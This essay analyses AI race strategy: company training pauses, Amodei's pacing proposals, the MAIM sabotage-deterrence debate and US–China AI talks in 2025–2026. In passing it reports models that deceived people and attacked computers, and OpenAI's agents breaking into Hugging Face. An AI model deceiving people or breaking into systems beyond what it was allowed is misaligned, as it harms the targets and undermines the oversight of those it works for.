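|---|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning, August | OpenAI | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | None reported |
| Hacking tests and riskier training, August | Anthropic | Several weeks | None reported |
| Training of the most capable models, September | OpenAI | No fixed end date reported | None reported; OpenAI acknowledged a competitive cost |
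| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | No new date reported | None reported |
| Pretraining of the next model, November | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Amodei cited the short lead to show that the delay was costly |

In his November essay, Amodei also argued against stopping altogether, on the grounds that authoritarian states might build AI first. He came closest to Aschenbrenner's idea when, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Aschenbrenner had expected a country with only a two-month lead to race without restraint. With a lead of perhaps six months, American companies showed some restraint, but they had not yet faced the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner was writing about.

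### A country's lead and a company's lead

Amodei said that American companies usually stayed within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeded six to 12 months, as reported in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, that would use up less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

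Suppose one company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of China. If it stops for six months, the rival reaches the same point after two. The United States still leads China by five months, but the world has gained only two months before someone builds the dangerous system:

time gained = the shorter of the pause and the gap to the next developer

A company that pauses alone therefore falls behind without adding much safety. If all American companies paused together, they could gain at most seven months before a Chinese developer caught up, compared with at most two months for a company pausing alone. They could gain more if Chinese developers also slowed down.

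Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said in July that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao had signed it. The signatories were not calling for an immediate pause.

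Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that, after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said prioritizing safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it. By October he was explaining three industry proposals to employees, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* doubted that all the developers would agree on one.

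On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor and understand their models better. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity alone would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, so Pachocki also wanted other measurements. He named no starting limit or date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

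Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. They argued that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's plan of 12 September has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately and has since begun. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Governments would help them do this, because competition law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted developers to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

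He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 researchers could study models that deceived people and attacked computers. AI had also begun to speed up its own development. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

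The extra year or two Amodei wanted is longer than the American lead. If China were six months behind and did not slow down, and the United States took an extra year to reach a critical capability, China would get there six months earlier. Amodei proposed widening the lead at the same time by stopping chip sales to China and cracking down on smuggling and remote access. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepted that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

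*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed that a company that builds a much stronger model be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the group's model to estimate what each measure would achieve. All the figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

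| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay has a much smaller effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If so, Anthropic still gave up very little of its lead and gained very little time. Its shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to do the company much harm.

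Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He shares Tegmark's goal but would keep the lead as a fallback in case negotiations failed.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump opposed a slowdown because of China. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, in a remark Kumari quotes from Reuters. He had used the same argument in May, when he cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models. Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly because a country could give up some of it without falling behind, but a president who thinks winning depends on staying ahead will be reluctant to give up any. The Democrats' victories in November's midterm elections may produce a Congress more willing to regulate, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

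China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run Global Times quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang as saying that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These criticisms concern American motives and don't address whether China would slow its own developers. The US and Chinese governments agreed later in September to hold talks on AI.

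The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* makes a related criticism using a mathematical model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The model has two competitors and four variables: the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei is planning for this case, but says that in the model the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it loses access to chips.

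Chip controls can still slow the sprint, which is all Aschenbrenner's argument requires. But they also give Chinese officials a reason to treat an American slowdown as a trick, which makes it harder to persuade them that the danger is real.

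## Sabotage as deterrence: the MAIM proposal

The democratic-lead strategy depends on China accepting that it has lost. But a government that expects to lose everything if a rival builds superintelligence may attack the project while an attack can still change the outcome. A longer lead could make this more likely, because the country behind would have less hope of catching up by ordinary means.

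Aschenbrenner foresaw that a rival might attack the leader's clusters, and his offer to China was partly meant to prevent this. In Situational Awareness, he expected rivals to be able to disable the clusters only for a limited period, before the leader pulled away for good. He also noted that forecasts of AGI and of China's readiness to invade Taiwan both pointed to about 2027. He relied on a large lead to get through the period of vulnerability, but that lead would also frighten the rival.

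### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turned this danger into an argument against racing at all. Corin Katzke works at the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman at Oxford. They don't argue that superintelligence is near or that it would decide wars. They accept two assumptions that they think any case for racing needs, and ask what follows from them:

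1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. States are fairly rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence would mean.

If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might risk a limited attack to stop it. Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which the United States could avoid that risk:

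- **Its rivals don't understand the stakes.** But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- **It hides the project.** They consider this unlikely, because rivals can watch its electricity use, buildings, chip supplies and researchers.
- **Its rivals think they can still win.** That requires a close race, in which the United States has no time to spare for safety.

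The last situation is the hardest to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's strategy. He wanted a two-year lead so that the leader could slow down, but by this argument a rival two years behind has the most reason to attack.

His plan to lock down American laboratories has a similar problem. Keeping Chinese spies out protects the lead, but it also raises the risk of war, because China may decide that force is the only option left if it can't keep pace by stealing.

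Katzke and Futerman describe two more dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and an advance fast enough to be decisive would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country, including its courts and elected officials.

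Many people describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman prefer a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. These are their illustrative payoffs for one state:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
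| This state races | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table gives this result only if the first number in each pair belongs to the state in the columns.) Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

A state would need only about 11 per cent confidence in its rival. This supports the claim that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

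The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing while the other side holds back. If it were 9, a state would need 50 per cent confidence in the other's restraint before holding back itself, and at 10 or more racing would always be at least as good as restraint. Katzke and Futerman chose a low number because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Much of their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about this number, since someone who thinks the winner would probably be safe would see a prisoner's dilemma instead.

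They concede that a rational state might accept terrible risks. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. A government that puts national survival first would go ahead, even though losing control could mean human extinction. It would hold back only if China were less likely to build superintelligence, which is what inspections are meant to ensure.

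Katzke and Futerman thought inspections could work because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would look different from civilian AI. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Companies train models and serve customers on the same chips, so an inspector could count the chips without learning what they were used for. Katzke and Futerman also warned that training spread over many sites would make control harder.

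### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, started from the same danger but did not rely on states trusting one another. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. Their proposed plan had three parts.

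**Deterrence** is the best-known part. The paper calls it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because each state expects this, none makes the attempt.

**Nonproliferation** aims to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from using AI to hack infrastructure or make biological weapons. States would track advanced chips, protect the weights of the strongest models and require safeguards on the models the public can use. The United States and China could both want this even while they compete.

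**Competitiveness** means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off supply. Under MAIM, a state can therefore keep developing AI as long as it doesn't try for sudden dominance.

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejected what it called the monopoly strategy, in which the United States races to build superintelligence first and then sets the terms. The paper argued that this strategy wrongly assumed China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a catastrophe, when it could act to prevent both. The paper also claimed that MAIM already described the position of the leading AI powers. Frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres and on companies with poor security, so a capable state could already disrupt a rival's project.

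Their responses can escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities that could threaten things unrelated to AI. A state that starts with the milder responses gives its rival time to back down.

"Superintelligence Strategy" suggested several steps to keep MAIM stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and how they would respond. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States would accept some inspection, and would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival concludes it must strike early or lose the chance.

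Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it was unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, concluded that it was both. The difference matters because sabotage could be likely without being a good way to keep the peace.

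### When a state would attack

The reasoning behind MAIM fits into one condition. A state attacks its rival's project if

s × q × L > C

Here s is the chance that sabotage works, q is the chance that the project would otherwise give the rival dominance, L is the loss the attacker would then suffer, and C is the cost of attacking, including the risk of retaliation. All four are the attacker's estimates, which may be wrong.

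With the invented values s = 0.5, q = 0.2, L = 100 and C = 8, the left side is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, which is greater than C, so the state attacks. If better protection lowers s to 0.3, the left side falls to 6 and the state does not attack. A believable threat of retaliation that raised C above 10 would also prevent the attack.

The condition helps distinguish the effects of different policies. A longer American lead raises China's estimate of q. Stronger defences lower s, though China might strike before they are ready. Putting data centres in remote places lowers C because an attack would kill fewer people, but this also makes an attack more likely. Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs would lower L if Beijing believed it. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" raises L, and Katzke and Futerman quote that phrase as a reason for America's rivals to be afraid.

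But an attack means that deterrence has failed. MAIM works as intended only if the leader sees that the condition holds and stops before anyone attacks. Many of the objections concern the leader's decision to stop.

### Seeing the danger in time

A state can't respond to a project it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold described this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers. The magazine's editor-in-chief is Hendrycks, whose own proposal the article criticises. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more and leaves little visible evidence. A breakthrough may also come faster than an intelligence agency can report it, and agencies would have to watch a dozen or more companies, many with several sites.

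Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and prepares to attack, but China is only building a national cloud service. In the opposite case, American spies miss an important new design and China gets superintelligence first. Spying can also make things worse, because an agent who checks on a project can steal from it.

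Arnold cites as evidence DeepSeek R1, which apparently surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations even though DeepSeek had already published the base model and the project was hardly secret. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also describes the difficulty of seeing a rival approach the critical threshold as a limit on comparisons with nuclear weapons.

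In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agreed that poor visibility raises the risk of war but thought this would be true in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They added that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, which would improve visibility.

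MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) had already called that last argument circular. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It pointed out that a state can't threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, so it can't use that threat to obtain the inspections that would let it detect one. To get around this, a state would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres. MIRI considered that closer to blackmail and could find no precedent for it.

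Even a government with good information needs to know what to look for. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, whereas AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami-slicing" problem, in which a country approaches superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war.

The MAIM proposal sets a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which a state could react. A model that writes ordinary software could quickly switch to improving itself, and some forecasters think it would then take only days or weeks to reach superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years.

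They also argue that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down a jet and is probably more careful as a result.

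These examples are of limited help because a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace is obvious when it happens, and only the response is uncertain. In AI research, the act that would provoke a response is hard to identify. AI systems already do part of the research at American companies, and no government is known to have said how large a part would be too much.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

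The leader might also protect its project by building underground, or by dividing training among many sites so that no single attack would stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Protecting them would take time and money that the leader needs for the race, and the attempt would warn its rivals.

That reply is fairly strong for today's models but may weaken as training gets cheaper. One commenter on Delaney's review assumed that efficiency improves threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide a project of that size in an ordinary office building. The danger depends on whether today's largest training runs, or something close to them, are enough to automate AI research.

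MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to an earlier one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

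Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, took this further. They argued that a state which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Suppose success is worth W to the leader, and an attack would do damage D on top of ending the project. If the leader is sure its rival will attack, racing still beats stopping when

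(1 − s) × W > s × D

If D is zero, any chance of success makes racing worthwhile. If s is 0.5 and W is 100 (again, invented numbers), D has to exceed 100 before the leader prefers to stop. The calculation leaves out the money a state saves by stopping early. Still, it shows why MIRI thinks sabotage alone would not deter anyone, and rivals would have to threaten wider punishment, with a greater risk of war.

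Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a leader that won't stop. Each act of sabotage takes resources away from the race and shows the leader how strongly its rival objects. A leader that ignores several warnings has revealed its intentions, and the rival can then justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable account of how to slow an opponent, but it describes escalation more than stable deterrence.

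MIRI instead proposes drawing the red lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments can see chip factories and large data centres, and could act years before a crisis. A major drawback is that such limits would also hold back AI that nobody considers dangerous. They would prevent the development of advanced AI, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want it to continue under the mutual threat of sabotage.

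### Escalation

MAIM also depends on the attacker surviving any retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Even if Chinese leaders expected American dominance, they might prefer it to nuclear war. In that case, C in the attack condition would be so large that no realistic values of s and q could outweigh it. If American leaders believe China has this preference, they have no reason to take its threat of sabotage seriously.

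The RAND analysts called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. They add that launching missiles at a data centre seems outrageous now, but mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The comparison is not reassuring, because five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

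Delaney tried to estimate how likely the whole sequence is. He put a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gave 60 per cent to China delaying American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, 60 per cent to the United States backing down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one analyst's guesses, which some readers thought too low and others too high. One reader thought low-level cyberattacks nearly certain but direct strikes unlikely, and his own estimate was about 60 per cent. Another doubted that elderly party officials would ever be confident enough about superintelligence to risk a war over it.

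### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The Center for AI Safety urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action", but neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have done so. No government has announced a red line for AI research or threatened to sabotage a rival's project. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, which fits the proposal's advice on communication but doesn't amount to deterrence.

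American security policy moved in the opposite direction. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers companies security help, which is sensible against spies and thieves but makes it harder for rivals to watch or disrupt a project. The government project that Aschenbrenner forecast has not appeared, so a rival that wanted to stop American superintelligence would have to attack commercial data centres that also serve millions of customers.

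In April 2025 MIRI asked why nobody was yet sabotaging AI projects, other than through export controls. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run since then, though successful covert sabotage might look like an ordinary fault. The lack of known sabotage counts against the claim that MAIM already describes the world, unless governments think the danger is still some way off. That explanation would fit the attack condition, under which Chinese officials have no reason to act if they believe that q is close to zero for now.

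States did attack data centres, but for reasons other than those MAIM describes. Iran's wartime strikes on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf provide some evidence for both sides of the debate about how much sabotage would delay an AI project. Amazon's services there had still not fully recovered after six months, about as long as the American lead over China. But the United Arab Emirates responded by planning to disperse and strengthen its data centres, much as MAIM's critics had predicted a determined state would.

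The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July raises a difficulty that the 2025 debate hardly considered. If agents that no government controls broke into a Chinese AI company, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for the first step on the American escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack. That may be true for the threat of sabotage, but a government deciding whether to retaliate still needs to know who was responsible.

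### Whether a lead of months helps

Wildeford and Delaney saw China's gap of about six months behind the United States as a reason to doubt the whole argument, because a country that stays so close is unlikely to be dominated. The gap is still roughly that size. Delaney adds that China may expect to follow quickly or steal what it needs, and so see no point in attacking.

A short lead lowers q, but it also raises s, because a rival can erase the lead by delaying the leader only a few months. Erasing a two-year lead would take two years of disruption. When the lead is short, sabotage that merely slows a project, which MIRI considers too weak, could therefore be enough.

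Hendrycks and Khoja think the months could become decisive once AI research is fully automated, because the leader might advance a long way before its rival also automated its research. The next table applies the attack condition to the three cases, with L = 100 and C = 8 as before. All the values are invented.

| American lead | s | q | s × q × L | Does China attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, steady progress | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3 | No |
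| Two years, steady progress | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12 | Yes |
| Six months, automated research | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | Yes |

The first row resembles the situation in 2026, which may be why nothing has happened. Smuggled chips, rented computing and distillation probably helped, because they let China stay close without using force. If Washington cuts off all three, q will rise and China will have fewer peaceful ways to lower it. Export controls also make China less able to build superintelligence itself, so this isn't a decisive argument against them, but supporters of the democratic-lead strategy rarely count it among the drawbacks.

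### What each strategy needs to be true

Both strategies assume, perhaps wrongly, that superintelligence would let one country dominate another that has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought that better sensors could find submarines and that swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles. The security researcher Sam Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that submarines are extremely hard to find, partly because the search area is tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would probably leave dozens of warheads that could still be launched. If Winter-Levy and Delaney are right, q is small, no one has much reason to attack, and a lead is worth less than its supporters hope.

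If dominance is possible, the strategies need different things:

| | Democratic-lead strategy | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The American lead | Long enough to spend some of it on safety | Short enough for a rival to erase |
| Secrets and data centres | Well protected | Visible and open to attack |
| China's reaction to falling behind | Accepts a bargain | Threatens sabotage and is believed |
| America's reaction to the threat | Keeps its lead until China gives in | Slows down to avoid a war |
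| Source of time for safety | The leader chooses to pause | Each side makes the other go slowly |

A government can't fully pursue both a protected lead and MAIM, since measures that protect a lead remove the mutual exposure that MAIM depends on. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more hardline version of the democratic-lead strategy that accepts this trade-off. The United States would strengthen its data centres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it preserves the chance of an American victory.

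The choice also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a slowdown that the two countries negotiate under threat, and an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. People who think the technology can't be made safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get the slowdown, while those who expect the safety problem to be manageable, or who fear Chinese influence more, will prefer the race. Research on inspections and controlling AI would help in either case.

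MAIM identifies a real weakness in the 2024 plan, but it has not shown that threats of sabotage would fix that weakness. It offers no reliable way to detect the danger in advance, and the sabotage most likely to stop a determined leader is also the most likely to start a war. A promise that America would not use superintelligence to overthrow other governments might reduce the danger with fewer drawbacks, because China would have less to lose. Delaney mentions that America could support such a promise by training its AI systems to refuse to help with regime change and to block the development of systems without that rule. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself to that extent, and sees little that could make it keep its promise once it had won.

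## Whether the lead gave the United States bargaining power with China

Aschenbrenner and Amodei expected that China, once it saw that it could not win, would accept limits on its AI in return for a share of the benefits. Aschenbrenner's offer also included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and their governments reached several understandings on AI. Three tests show how closely these resemble the bargain of 2024:

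1. China concedes something it had refused before.
2. The American lead in AI explains the concession better than tariffs, minerals or the two presidents' personal relationship.
3. The United States offers access or benefits in return for limits.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in a November 2024 statement that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese models were only about three months behind American ones at the time, so China accepted this rule about military AI without facing a large American lead. A later agreement counts as a new concession only if it goes further than this one.

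### Minerals and the truce of October 2025

China had leverage of its own in the negotiations. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of several critical minerals, including gallium, germanium and antimony, in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls. Manufacturers use these minerals in products from chips to military equipment. The Bloomberg report *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, published in the Hindustan Times, cites American government estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite. During the trade war of 2025, Beijing's export controls helped make Washington back down.

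Trump and Xi reached a truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, according to Wikipedia's *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. China suspended the mineral ban until 27 November 2026 and paused further controls on rare earths, a group of metals whose supply it also dominates. The truce also included tariff relief. The two governments later extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

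In 2024 O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its partners accounted for more than 90 per cent of the chip supply chain's value. But a country's share of the value is a poor measure of its power to stop production. Gallium makes up a tiny part of the cost of a finished product, but a factory that needs it can't run without it. The American lead in AI did not protect the United States from pressure over such materials.

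### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China had accepted such talks before, when officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

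The summit's other results were modest. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals. Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve, and planned to watch semiconductors, among other subjects. Fudan University was more hopeful and thought the meeting had given talks on AI a more practical framework.

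### Washington, September 2026

The AI talks began as part of the trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place during a round of economic consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI emergencies when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

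Xi's state visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the best-documented AI agreement of the year, because both governments published accounts of it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two elements, and both documents date the next exchange to November. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list calls it AI throughout, so the claim about the name rests on the American account.

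Neither government had to give up much to agree to the dialogue and incident channel. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the fact sheet doesn't define "incident". Berkowitz adds that nobody had explained what each government would tell the other. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

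The United States wanted China to end large-scale distillation of American models, the AI concession that would have helped American companies most. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the summit's agenda. China's list of September outcomes has no item on distillation or intellectual property.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also described the new relationship in terms that conflict with the 2024 strategy. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said it required each country to respect the other's choice of social system and neither to seek "unilateral absolute advantage". Aschenbrenner and Amodei both wanted the kind of advantage Wang ruled out. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would meet the condition about social systems, but Amodei's hope that democracies would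 use AI to help dissidents would not.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Two claims about the meeting go beyond what the governments had put in writing in September, and both come from Americans on television. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's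 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

China's account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but the only new agreement is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The readout contains nothing about guardrails, military AI or a November session of the dialogue, though it includes a statement by Trump that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Washington had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the talks in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, published by The Straits Times.

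| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Who confirms an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Both governments, in writing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Both governments, in writing |
| The name "super intelligence" | Agreed in September | Uses "AI" | The White House only |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent before Shenzhen | Absent from the Shenzhen readout | Nobody so far |
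| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in Shenzhen, undefined | Absent from the readout | Trump only |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen | Xi calls for human control of AI in general | Bessent only |

The military understanding is the best candidate for a real concession. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares it with the Biden–Xi statement and notes that Bessent described a wider range of operations than nuclear strikes. China would also have to give something up under a strict rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents.

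But VOA also reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Under the looser version, a commander could approve a week of automated strikes in advance, which would hardly slow anyone down. Until the governments publish terms and a way to check them, the agreement does not clearly pass the first test.

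Trump's remarks about guardrails are weaker still. On the day he made them, he also told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Euronews headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), is a fair summary of the day.

### How Washington used its chips

Chips were the most obvious thing the United States could trade. But when it approved H200 sales to China, none of the published conditions required China to limit its own AI, which was the kind of return envisioned in 2024. The sales therefore fail the third test, although the timing of the approval, less than six weeks after the Busan truce, makes the decision look like a concession.

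Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which made them even less useful as an incentive. After Shenzhen, Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

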